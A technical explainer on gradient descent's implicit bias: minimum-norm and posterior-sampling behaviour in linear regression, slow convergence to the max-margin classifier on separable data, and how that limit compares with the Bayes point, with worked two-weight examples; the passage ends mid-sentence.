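# Implicit biases of gradient descent that norms and prior volume do not explain

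## What would it mean for a norm or a prior to explain what gradient descent learns?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks usually have far more weights than examples, so many weight settings match the examples perfectly, and these settings can disagree about inputs outside the training set. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes that most of them do poorly on new data, yet gradient-based training seems to find ones that do well. One common explanation is that training ends at the smallest solution, by some measure of the size of the weights. Another is that training ends at about the same kind of solution a random search would find, because such solutions occupy most of the volume of weight settings that match the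 examples.

Both explanations are correct for linear regression, so it is a good setting for defining what each one claims. The answer also matters for AI safety, where some arguments predict which goals an AI system will acquire by counting the goals that fit its training. Such a count is informative only if training behaves somewhat like the random search.

### Training and its many solutions

The training loss L(w) is a number that measures how badly the weights w fit the training examples. When the labels are real numbers, the usual choice is the squared difference between output and label. Gradient descent starts from initial weights w(0), normally random, and repeats the update

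w ← w − η∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, and the learning rate η scales the step. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate goes to zero, where the steps merge into a smooth path. Many theorems concern gradient flow because, as Vardi notes, it is often easier to analyze.

An interpolating solution is a weight setting that fits the training data exactly. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others when no explicit penalty in the loss explains it.

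Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input x = (1, 2) with the label y = 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit this example. They form a straight line in the plane, which includes (5, 0), (1, 2), (0, 2.5) and (−95, 50). These four settings all predict 10 for the new input (2, 4), because it is twice the training input. For the new input (1, 0), they predict 5, 1, 0 and −95. The training example doesn't determine which of these is right, so the model's prediction for (1, 0) depends on the training procedure and its starting point.

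### Measuring size: norms and quasi-norms

A norm assigns a size to every weight vector. Only the zero vector has size zero, multiplying a vector by a number c multiplies its size by |c|, and the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes (the triangle inequality). For two weights, the Euclidean norm is ordinary length, √(w₁² + w₂²), and the ℓ₁ norm is |w₁| + |w₂|.

A quasi-norm keeps the first two properties but lets the triangle inequality fail by up to a constant factor. One example is (√|w₁| + √|w₂|)². Under this measure, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, while their sum has size 4. Minimizing such a measure favors vectors with many zeros. Vardi describes deep networks with diagonal weight matrices whose implicit bias in classification takes the form of a quasi-norm.

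Which solution is smallest depends on the norm. On the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the point with the smallest Euclidean norm is (1, 2), and the point with the smallest ℓ₁ norm is (0, 2.5). So the claim that training finds the smallest solution has little content without a specified norm.

### Measuring volume: priors and posteriors

A prior is a probability distribution over weights, fixed before seeing the training data. The natural candidate is the initialization distribution, from which the starting weights for gradient descent are drawn. The prior volume of a set of weights is its probability under the prior. The posterior is the prior conditioned on the weights fitting the training data.

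People who call training "Bayesian" can mean that it yields a posterior sample, the posterior average or the posterior mode. A sample is one weight setting drawn at random from the posterior. The average combines the predictions of all the fitting settings, weighted by their posterior probability. The mode is the setting with the highest posterior density. Averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the predictions in a linear model, but not in general. Suppose a model predicts u²x and must map x = 1 to 4. The weights 2 and −2 both fit, and under a symmetric prior their average is 0, which predicts 0, while the average of their predictions is 4.

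Guess and Check produces a posterior sample without using gradients. It repeatedly draws weights from the prior until a set fits the training data. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) count a draw as fitting when its training loss falls below a small threshold, and point out that a full run amounts to a single draw from the posterior. The procedure is too slow for anything large. Even in the two-weight example, with independent standard normal priors on the weights and a tolerance of 0.01 on the prediction, only about one draw in 3,400 succeeds.

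Guess and Check provides a baseline for judging gradient descent. Under the volume hypothesis, weights that generalize well fill most of the volume of weights that fit the training data. If this is true, Guess and Check generalizes well, and we need no special bias of gradient descent to explain why trained networks do too. The hypothesis contradicts Vardi's remark that most fitting solutions generalize poorly, at least if "most" refers to prior volume. Alexander and colleagues report that experiments on real networks have so far produced evidence both for and against the hypothesis.

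### Linear regression, where both explanations succeed

In the two-weight example, the loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Its gradient is the current error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, times the input (1, 2). Every step is therefore along (1, 2), forwards or backwards, whatever the current weights are.

If the weights start at (0, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1, the error halves at each step. The weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and converge to (1, 2). If the weights start at (3, 0) instead, the initial prediction is 3, so training has to raise it by 2. Moving the weights by c times (1, 2) raises the prediction by 5c, so c = 0.4 and the endpoint is (3.4, 0.8). Both endpoints fit the data perfectly, but they differ because the two starts differ in a direction that the training example does not constrain.

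The general case works the same way. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. The gradient of ½‖Xw − y‖² is Xᵀ(Xw − y), a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent can only move within the span of the inputs. Split the starting weights into a part inside this span and a part perpendicular to it. Training replaces the first part with the one vector in the span that fits the data, and leaves the second part alone:

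endpoint = (interpolating solution inside the span) + (perpendicular part of the start)

If gradient flow starts at zero, the perpendicular part is zero, so the endpoint is the interpolating solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this with Pythagoras's theorem. Any other interpolating solution differs from this one by a vector perpendicular to the span, and adding that vector increases the norm. From any other start, gradient flow reaches the interpolating solution nearest to the start in Euclidean distance, which is why (3, 0) leads to (3.4, 0.8).

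Suppose the prior is an isotropic Gaussian, meaning that each weight has an independent normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. Its density depends only on the Euclidean length of the weight vector and decreases with that length. The minimum-norm solution therefore has the highest density among the weights that fit the data, so it is the posterior mode. The posterior is also symmetric around this solution, so it is the posterior mean as well.

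The same result can be stated in terms of an explicit penalty. *Bayesian Linear Regression, Approximate Inference* (Sutherland, 2023) explains that minimizing a squared-error loss plus a multiple of the squared Euclidean norm gives the posterior mode under a Gaussian prior with Gaussian label noise. Zhao shows that as the penalty shrinks to zero, this solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolant that gradient flow reaches without a penalty when it starts from zero.

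If w(0) is instead drawn from the isotropic Gaussian prior, gradient descent converges to an exact sample from the posterior. Under this prior, the part of the weights inside the span of the inputs is statistically independent of the part perpendicular to it, so conditioning on the data fixes the first part and leaves the distribution of the second unchanged. Gradient descent likewise moves the first part of each draw to the value that fits the data and leaves the second part where it started. In the example with unit variance, the posterior consists of the points (1, 2) + t(2, −1)/√5, where t is a standard normal number, and the endpoints of gradient descent have the same distribution.

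Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented this result in *Sample-then-optimize posterior sampling for Bayesian linear models* at the 2017 NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) restates it for overparameterized regression without label noise. With label noise, the method also requires randomly perturbing the labels and adding a penalty that pulls the weights towards their random starting values. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) derives this form of the objective.

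One practical use of the result is estimating how uncertain a trained network is. In *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. They then run gradient descent from many starting points, each made by adding Gaussian noise to those weights, and use the spread of the resulting predictions as the uncertainty estimate. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) relies on the same theorem.

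These successes are distinct, though easy to confuse because one short calculation establishes them all. A posterior sample is far from the posterior average when there are many weights. With 1,000 weights and 100 independent training inputs, 900 directions remain unconstrained, so a typical posterior sample lies about √900 = 30 prior standard deviations from the minimum-norm solution. The sample also predicts worse. If the true weights came from the prior, the sample's expected squared error on new inputs would be twice that of the posterior average, because the sample adds random variation in the directions that the data leave unconstrained.

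### How the agreement breaks

The sampling result requires the starting weights to be equally random in every direction. If w₁ in the same example is instead drawn with variance 4 and w₂ with variance 1, and this distribution is also the prior, the posterior mean moves to (2.5, 1.25), because the prior now makes large values of w₁ more likely. Gradient descent still moves only along (1, 2), and over many random starts its endpoints still average (1, 2). Their spread is also wrong, with a standard deviation of about 1.84 along the line of solutions, against 1.58 for the posterior. The model is still linear, and the mismatch arises because the gradient updates don't account for the different scales of the starting weights.

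Very wide neural networks have the same problem. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained on squared error behaves like a linear model. At initialization the network is a random function with one covariance, but training changes that function according to another, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a step to fit one input changes the output on another. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains that the two match if only the last layer trains, but not if all layers do, in which case the trained network is not a sample from a Bayesian posterior. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) likewise treats exact Bayesian inference as a very special case of training an ensemble of wide networks. He and colleagues correct the mismatch in networks where all layers train by adding a random, untrainable function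 to each network, which supplies the missing variance.

On the norm side, changing how the weights enter the model is enough to change the norm. Vardi discusses a network that computes the same linear predictions but writes each weight as a difference of squares, wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ². Start every aᵢ and bᵢ at the same value α, so that the initial w is zero whatever α is. For the data point x = (1, 2), y = 5, one can solve the gradient flow by hand: each wᵢ equals 2α² sinh(c·xᵢ), where c is the number that makes the prediction equal 5. The endpoints are:

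| Starting value α | Endpoint (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) |

With the same data and the same initial predictions, gradient descent finds the solution with the minimum Euclidean norm when the initialization scale α is large, and approaches the one with the minimum ℓ₁ norm when α is tiny. A norm can still explain each extreme, but we need to know the parameterization and α to say which norm.

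For some models no such function exists. One example is a single neuron with the ReLU activation, which outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise, trained by gradient flow from zero on squared error. Vardi reports that any function of the weights whose minimum correctly predicted the endpoint on every dataset would have to be constant on all nonzero weights, and so would predict nothing. However, the endpoint's Euclidean norm is at most twice the smallest possible among weights that fit the data. The norm is therefore still a decent guide to how large the solution will be, even though minimizing it doesn't always give the exact solution.

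### The tests

With these cases in hand, the two explanations turn into questions that one can put to any training procedure:

1. Is there one norm or quasi-norm, fixed in advance, such that training always ends at the interpolating solution that is smallest by that measure, or nearest to the start if the start is not zero?
2. Is the endpoint a typical posterior sample, so that training from many random starts gives roughly the same distribution of solutions as Guess and Check?
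3. Is the endpoint the posterior average or the posterior mode?

A single run is rarely enough to answer the second question. In the example with unit variance, the endpoint (3.4, 0.8) is a rare sample, about 2.7 standard deviations from the center of the posterior. But the starting point (3, 0) is also rare, and gradient descent from random starts still samples the posterior exactly. Answering the question requires comparing the whole distribution of endpoints with the posterior, or finding a property that nearly all posterior samples share and the endpoint lacks.

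All three tests require fixing the norm or the prior before training, because otherwise any endpoint can pass them. The crudest way to cheat is to put all of the prior's probability on the endpoint once it is known, which makes the endpoint the sample, the average and the mode. A less obvious way is to give w₁ and w₂ normal priors with mean zero and variances 3.4 and 0.4. The posterior mean and mode are then exactly (3.4, 0.8), the point that gradient descent reached from (3, 0). The same point also minimizes the weighted Euclidean norm √(w₁²/3.4 + w₂²/0.4). Someone who saw only this prior and this endpoint might conclude that training had found the Bayesian answer.

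When the label changes from 5 to 10, the invented prior no longer matches the result of gradient descent. Starting from (3, 0), gradient descent now ends at (4.4, 2.8), while the prior's mean is at (6.8, 1.6).

The scale of the prior must be specified for the same reason. Gradient descent initialized with a standard deviation of 0.001 ends very close to the minimum-norm solution. Those endpoints are typical posterior samples under a prior with the same standard deviation, but when there are many weights, they are very atypical under a prior with standard deviation 1. Anyone who claims that training draws samples from the posterior therefore needs to specify the prior, and the initialization distribution is the least arbitrary choice.

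## Why does gradient descent on separable data approach the max-margin classifier?

If some linear classifier labels every training example correctly, gradient descent on the usual loss makes the weights grow without bound. Their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training point. This limit is the same wherever training starts, whereas in linear regression the endpoint depends on the starting point. A norm chosen in advance therefore explains the limit, but training approaches it so slowly that real runs stop well short of it.

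### A loss with no minimum

A linear classifier labels an input x by the sign of w·x, a weighted sum of x's coordinates. The training labels are +1 or −1, and the data are linearly separable if some w gives every example the right sign. To simplify notation, we multiply each input by its label, so all labels become +1 and w fits the data when w·x is positive on every example.

Logistic regression minimizes the sum of ln(1 + e^(−w·x)) over the examples. The exponential loss, the sum of e^(−w·x), is almost identical once the outputs are large. Both losses are positive for every w. If w separates the data, 10w has a lower loss than w, so the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. But w and 10w label every input the same way, because the classifier depends only on the direction w/‖w‖.

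The margin of a separating w is its smallest output divided by its length, min(w·x)/‖w‖, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Rescale w so that its smallest output is exactly 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, so the largest margin belongs to the shortest such vector. Finding it is the problem of the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM):

minimize ‖w‖² subject to w·x ≥ 1 for every training example

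Here the Euclidean norm enters, although the training loss contains no penalty on it.

### An exact solution for two examples

A classifier fits the two positive examples (1, 0) and (0, 3) when w₁ and w₂ are both positive, so every direction between 0° and 90° from the first axis works. The Bayes point, the center of mass of these classifiers, is at 45°. The shortest vector with w₁ ≥ 1 and 3w₂ ≥ 1 is (1, 1/3), at an angle of 18.4°.

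Under the exponential loss e^(−w₁) + e^(−3w₂), gradient flow follows

dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁) and dw₂/dt = 3e^(−3w₂)

The two equations don't interact, and from a start at zero their solution is

w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ⅓ ln(1 + 9t)

If the weights start at (a, b) instead, the 1 inside the first logarithm becomes e^a and the 1 inside the second becomes e^(3b). The table gives the angle of the weights for three starting points, and the loss for the start at zero.

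| Time t | Loss from (0, 0) | Angle from (0, 0) | Angle from (5, 0) | Angle from (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 32.1° | 16.5° | 51.4° |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 23.7° | 23.3° | 25.2° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000011 | 21.1° | 21.1° | 21.1° |
| Limit | 0 | 18.4° | 18.4° | 18.4° |

Starting from zero, the weights first move at 71.6°, because the longer example (0, 3) has the larger gradient. As the output on (0, 3) grows, its gradient shrinks, and the example (1, 0) has relatively more influence on the weights. Late in training both outputs grow like ln t, and the output on (0, 3) is larger by ln 9, or about 2.2. Because this difference stays constant while both outputs grow, their ratio tends to 1, so the weights approach the direction w₁ = 3w₂, which is the max-margin direction.

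### The general argument

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier on every linearly separable dataset, from any starting weights, if the learning rate η is small enough for the loss to keep falling. Their argument is easiest to follow with the exponential loss, where each gradient descent step adds η times the sum of e^(−w·x) x to the weights.

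First, the weights must diverge. Let w* be any separating vector. Every term in the step has a positive inner product with w*, so the gradient is never zero at finite weights. But gradient descent with a small learning rate drives the gradient to zero, which is possible only if the output on every example goes to infinity.

Suppose the direction of the weights converges. Each example's output then grows in proportion to its margin, while its contribution to the gradient is scaled by e^(−w·x). An example with output 10 is scaled by a factor about 22,000 times larger than an example with output 20. Eventually the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors. The accumulated steps also become much larger than the starting weights, so the limit direction is a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients.

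Scale the limit so that its smallest output is 1, and call it ŵ. It satisfies

ŵ = Σ αₙxₙ, with αₙ ≥ 0, and αₙ = 0 unless ŵ·xₙ = 1

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the SVM problem, the general conditions for an optimum under inequality constraints. For this problem they guarantee that ŵ is the shortest vector whose outputs are all at least 1. If v is any other such vector, then ŵ·v = Σ αₙ(xₙ·v) ≥ Σ αₙ = Σ αₙ(xₙ·ŵ) = ‖ŵ‖², so v can't be shorter than ŵ. In the two-point example the coefficients are 1 and 1/9, since (1, 1/3) = 1·(1, 0) + (1/9)·(0, 3).

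The same exponential also determines the growth rate. The smallest output, m, rises at a rate proportional to e^(−m), so e^m grows in proportion to the training time t and m grows like ln t.

This sketch assumed that the direction settles. To remove the assumption, Soudry and colleagues write the weights as

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

and show that the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. In the exceptional cases it grows no faster than ln ln t, which is still negligible beside ln t. In the two-point example from zero, ρ(t) tends to (0, ⅓ ln 9), or about (0, 0.73).

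As in linear regression, training does not change the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the inputs. But here the rest of the weight vector grows without limit, so the perpendicular part has no effect on the limit direction, and random starts all lead to the same classifier.

The result is specific to gradient descent and to how the weights enter the model. In one of the simulations by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight, fitted all the training data but did not approach the max-margin direction. They also point out that if the intercept b is treated as the weight on a constant input of 1, as is usual, gradient descent minimizes ‖w‖² + b². The standard SVM leaves b out of the norm, so the two can choose different boundaries.

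### How slowly the direction converges

The training loss falls like 1/t, while the distance between w/‖w‖ and the max-margin direction falls only like 1/ln t for almost every dataset. The margin approaches its maximum at the same 1/ln t rate. Halving the remaining error in direction therefore requires roughly squaring the training time. In the two-point example, the direction does not come within one degree of its limit until t ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶.

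The classifier can keep changing long after it labels every training example correctly. If the max-margin classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong, the loss on that example grows like ln t, because the growing weights keep raising the probability assigned to the wrong label. The held-out loss, which practitioners often use to decide when to stop training, can therefore rise while the number of held-out mistakes falls.

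Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Most of that improvement came before the network had fitted its training data. By epoch 400, with 0.07% of training examples still wrong, the validation error was already 9.1%, and the remaining 3,600 epochs lowered it by 0.2 percentage points. The experiment fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that the late increase in margin improves accuracy much.

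Changing the loss can change both how fast gradient descent converges and which classifier it approaches. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) studied which losses lead to the max-margin direction. The answer depends on the tail of the loss, meaning how fast its slope vanishes as the output grows. If the slope vanishes faster than any inverse power of the output, and the weights and gradients settle in direction, the limit is the max-margin classifier, under some technical conditions that exclude oscillating tails. With a polynomial tail, the limit is generally a different classifier.

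The two-point example makes the reason visible. Replace the exponential loss with 1/(1 + w·x), which has a polynomial tail. Gradient flow from zero now gives

(1 + w₁)³ = 1 + 3t and (1 + 3w₂)³ = 1 + 27t

The output on (0, 3) ends up larger than the output on (1, 0) by a constant factor, the cube root of 9 or about 2.08. Under the exponential loss it was larger by a constant amount, which became negligible as both outputs grew. A constant factor still matters however large the outputs get, so the angle converges to 34.7° instead of 18.4°.

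Nacson and colleagues find that, among the loss tails that lead to the max margin, the exponential tail converges fastest with a fixed learning rate. Convergence is slow mostly because the gradient vanishes. If the learning rate grows in inverse proportion to the gradient's length, the error in the margin under exponential loss falls like ln t/√t, far faster than 1/ln t.

### From linear classifiers to networks

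Much of this argument also applies to homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by α^L for some fixed L. Fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. As in the linear case, scaling up the weights makes a correct network more confident without changing the labels it predicts.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that once the training loss is small enough, a smoothed version of the normalized margin increases over time. (The normalized margin is the smallest output divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights.) They also connected the limit to an SVM-like problem in the network's own weights:

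minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to an output of at least 1 on every training example

For gradient flow, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point of this problem. Lyu and Li assumed that the direction converges, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved it in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*.

For a linear classifier, any weights that satisfy the KKT conditions are the shortest solution. The proof relied on the outputs being linear in the weights. A network's outputs are not, so a KKT point may be a global minimum, a local minimum or neither, like a point where the gradient of an ordinary function is zero.

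Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, showed that the limit can be neither a global nor a local optimum of the max-margin problem. Their simplest case is a network that computes u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, trained on the single positive example (1, 2) from the start u = v = (1, 0). Because u₂ and v₂ start at zero, their gradients are zero and they never change. The limit is u = v = (1, 0), with a squared norm of 2. For small ε > 0, the weights u = v = (√(1 − ε), √(ε/2)) also give an output of 1, but their squared norm is 2 − ε. These weights approach the limit as ε goes to zero, so there are solutions with smaller norm arbitrarily close to it.

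Random initialization would never produce that starting point. Their ReLU example is harder to dismiss. It has two hidden neurons and two positive examples, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4). Suppose that one neuron is initially active on both examples, with a positive output weight, and the other is active on neither. The inactive neuron gets no gradient, so the active one must fit both examples alone. Scaled to give outputs of 1, the limit has a squared norm of 8. Using one neuron for each example would reduce it to about 3.9. Letting the inactive neuron contribute even slightly to the outputs would also lower the norm, so the limit isn't a local optimum.

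If the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, about 0.6% of random starts meet these conditions. Vardi and colleagues also show that the gap can be arbitrarily large when the two inputs point in nearly opposite directions. The failure can also occur without idle neurons. They construct a network with four hidden neurons, all with nonzero weights in the limit, that does not reach a local optimum.

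They also show that fully connected linear networks, which are products of weight matrices with no activation function, reach the global optimum at any depth, and that the classifier they compute is the ordinary max-margin one. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the limit is a local optimum, though not necessarily a global one, if every hidden neuron receives a nonzero input on every training example. The Euclidean norm of the weights thus constrains where homogeneous networks can end up, but often doesn't determine it. The KKT point that training reaches can depend on the initial weights, even though the limit for a linear model doesn't. For networks that are not homogeneous, including those with skip connections, Vardi described the implicit bias in his 2022 survey as not well understood.

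### Large learning rates

The theorem for linear classifiers requires a learning rate low enough that the loss never rises. Neural networks often train at higher rates, where the loss fluctuates in the short run and falls only over longer periods. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that logistic regression still approaches the max-margin direction at any constant learning rate, with an error that falls like 1/ln t. They assume that the support vectors span the data, among other mild conditions.

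The proof splits the weights into a component along the max-margin direction and a sideways component. The slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1, which limits how far one step can overshoot sideways. Every step also increases the component along the max-margin direction. As that component grows, the gradients shrink, so the sideways steps shrink and the oscillation dies out.

Convergence at high learning rates depends on the logistic loss having a bounded slope. Under the exponential loss, an overshoot can produce a huge gradient, which causes a larger overshoot in the other direction. Wu, Braverman and Lee give an example with two positive examples, (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), where γ is below 1/4. With a learning rate of 4 or more, and starting weights that are not too close to balanced, the loss goes to infinity and the second weight changes sign at every step, so the direction of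 the weights never settles. At low learning rates, the weights converge to the same direction under both losses.

A high learning rate can greatly delay convergence even when it doesn't change the limit. Gong and Li (2026) note in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that when no two examples have a negative inner product, no step can lower any output, so the loss never oscillates. The two-point example meets this condition because its inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 3), are perpendicular. With a learning rate of 10, the first step of logistic regression takes the weights from zero to (5, 15), at 71.6°. The output on (0, 3) is now 45, and its gradient is so small that w₂ will not move noticeably for more than 10¹⁷ steps, while w₁ keeps growing. After a million steps the angle is about 43°, compared with about 22° at a learning rate of 0.1. The run at the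 higher rate has the worse margin, although its training loss is about 100 times lower.

Much of the later work on this problem concerns how fast the loss falls. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* that the loss stops oscillating within a number of steps proportional to the learning rate. Training for T steps with a learning rate proportional to T can therefore reach a loss of roughly 1/T². On one of their datasets, no constant learning rate that keeps the loss from rising can reach a loss lower than about 1/T.

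The oscillation is much shorter than that bound suggests. For two-dimensional data, *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) bounds its length independently of the learning rate η, once η is high enough, and conjectures that the same holds in any dimension. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) disproves the conjecture. With n examples in d dimensions and a sufficiently small margin, the worst-case length grows like (ln η)^k, where k is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2. It grows because an example with a negligible gradient can repeatedly become important again as the other examples change the weights. Gong and Li independently proved an upper bound that is also a power of ln η. Fast convergence doesn't require oscillation, though. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient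 Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) achieves it with a learning rate that increases on a fixed schedule and avoids the unstable regime.

These speed results don't carry over to the margin. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues explain that when the learning rate grows with the training budget, existing theorems on implicit bias no longer apply, and that their own bound on the length of the weights is too loose to guarantee a good margin. The two-point run at a learning rate of 10, for example, reached a very low loss with its weights pointing far from the limit direction.

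### Stopping at a finite time

For a linear classifier, the Euclidean norm explains the direction the weights approach but not their direction when training stops. At t = 10, the three starts in the table give angles of 32.1°, 16.5° and 51.4°, so no rule that ignores the start can predict all of them. An exact norm rule fails even for the run from zero, which is at 32.1°. A penalty on the Euclidean norm would instead give the lowest-loss vector of the same length, which is at about 29°.

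In deeper models, stopping early can change which norm the solution reflects. Vardi describes work showing this in some of the diagonal networks whose limit follows a quasi-norm. If training stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰, and the initial weights are large relative to that target, the solution reflects the Euclidean norm instead. The loss is tiny in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from the loss alone which bias operated.

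A classifier that is still far from the max-margin limit can generalize well. Vardi also cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that, long before the direction converges, gradient descent achieves a good margin on enough of the training examples to guarantee good performance on new data. The few examples closest to the boundary determine the limit, but they have only a small effect on how well the classifier predicts.

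## How far is the max-margin classifier from the Bayesian average?

Logistic regression on separable data approaches the max-margin classifier, so a norm explains its limit. In linear regression, the minimum-norm solution is also the posterior mode and the posterior mean. In classification, the max-margin direction is the limit of the posterior mode as the prior gets wider, but the posterior average is usually a different classifier. If the prior is right, the average also makes fewer errors than the max-margin classifier. The gap depends on the lengths of the inputs and the shape of the version space.

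### The sample, the vote and the Bayes point

A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights, so the natural prior is uniform over directions. Drawing the weights from an isotropic Gaussian produces this prior. Conditioning on the training labels then gives a posterior that is uniform over the version space.

The Gibbs classifier is one direction drawn from this posterior, which is what Guess and Check produces. The Bayes vote labels each new input by the majority opinion of the whole posterior. Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell (2001), in *Bayes Point Machines*, show that no learning algorithm has a lower average error than the vote, provided that the true labeling rule is itself a draw from the prior. But computing the vote requires many classifiers, and there is generally no single linear classifier that reproduces it. The Bayes point, the center of mass of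 the version space, is a cheap substitute. (Strictly, Herbrich and colleagues reserve the name for the single classifier that best imitates the vote, and use the center of mass to approximate it.)

The Bayes point gives the same label as the majority vote of the posterior on every input if the version space is symmetric about its center of mass. With two weights, the version space is an arc, which is always symmetric, so the Bayes point always agrees with the vote.

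With three weights, the center of mass and the vote can disagree. Suppose the version space is a small triangle on the sphere of directions. A new input divides the triangle along a line between the directions that label it +1 and those that label it −1. A line through the center of mass parallel to one edge cuts off a smaller triangle with 4/9 of the area. If the line is slightly closer to that edge, the smaller triangle contains the center of mass but still has less than half the area, so the vote gives the input the opposite label.

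*Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (Bernstein, Farhang and Yue, 2021) uses an inequality from convex geometry to show that, on any input, at least 1/e of the posterior (about 37%) agrees with the center of mass (the Bayes point). So whenever the Bayes point makes a mistake, at least that fraction of posterior samples makes the same mistake, and the Bayes point's error rate is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the average error rate of a sample. The same reasoning gives a factor of 2 for the majority vote. Both factors are worst cases, and averaging usually reduces the error.

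### The center of a ball and the center of mass

Each training example x excludes the directions with w·x < 0, so the plane w·x = 0 is a wall of the version space. The distance from a unit-length direction w to that wall is w·x/‖x‖. If all inputs have the same length, maximizing the smallest w·x is the same as maximizing the distance to the nearest wall. Herbrich and colleagues therefore describe the max-margin direction as the center of the largest ball that fits inside the version space.

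This description fails if the inputs have different lengths. In the two-point example, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 3), the version space is the arc from 0° to 90°, with the Bayes point at 45° and the max-margin direction at 18.4°. Replacing (0, 3) with (0, 1) would move the max-margin direction to 45°, but it would leave the version space and the Bayes point unchanged, because the sign of w·x doesn't depend on the length of x. The whole gap in this example therefore comes from the margin's dependence on input length.

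Equal lengths don't guarantee agreement when there are more than two weights. Take three positive examples of length 1:

(0.28, 0.96, 0), (0.28, −0.96, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

The first two inputs point in nearly opposite directions, so they restrict w to a narrow wedge around the plane w₂ = 0. The third requires w₃ > 0. The version space is a long sliver on the sphere, about 33° wide where w₃ = 0 and narrowing to a point at (0, 0, 1). The largest ball that fits inside it is near the wide end, so the max-margin direction is only 15.6° above the plane w₃ = 0. The center of mass is higher, at 32.8°, because the narrow part also has volume.

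Herbrich and colleagues observed the effect of the version space's shape in a simulation with ten training points in three dimensions, labeled by a random linear rule. When the version space was compact, the max-margin classifier misclassified 6.1% of test points and the Bayes point 6.0%. When it was elongated, the error rates were 15.1% and 8.0%. They chose these two cases as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often the gap is large.

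### Gradient flow passes the Bayes point

In the two-point example, gradient flow on the exponential loss starts from zero at 71.6° and ends at 18.4°, so it must cross 45° on the way. It does so when w₁ = w₂:

ln(1 + t) = ⅓ ln(1 + 9t), or (1 + t)³ = 1 + 9t

Expanding the cube and dividing by t leaves t² + 3t − 6 = 0, so t = (√33 − 3)/2 ≈ 1.37. The loss is then about 0.50 and still falling, so the flow continues past the Bayes point. Whether and when the flow crosses 45° also depends on where it starts. From (0, 3) it crosses at t ≈ 19, and from (5, 0) it never does.

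Suppose the prior is right, so the true direction is uniform on the arc, and new inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. Two classifiers separated by an angle θ then disagree on a fraction θ/180° of inputs. The Bayes point is on average 22.5° from the true direction, which gives an error rate of 12.5%. A posterior sample, which is a random classifier that fits the data, is on average 30° away, for an error rate of 16.7%. The max-margin direction, which is the limit of gradient descent, does slightly worse than the posterior sample, at 30.3° away on average and an error rate of 16.9%.

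Gradient descent converges to 18.4° from every starting point, whereas posterior samples would spread evenly between 0° and 90°. The limit is therefore not a posterior sample, although 18.4° would not be unusual as a single draw from the arc.

### The mode and the mean under a wide prior

To compare gradient descent with a posterior over weights instead of directions, suppose each weight has an independent normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation s, and let 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) be the probability that the model assigns to the correct label of x. The posterior mode then minimizes

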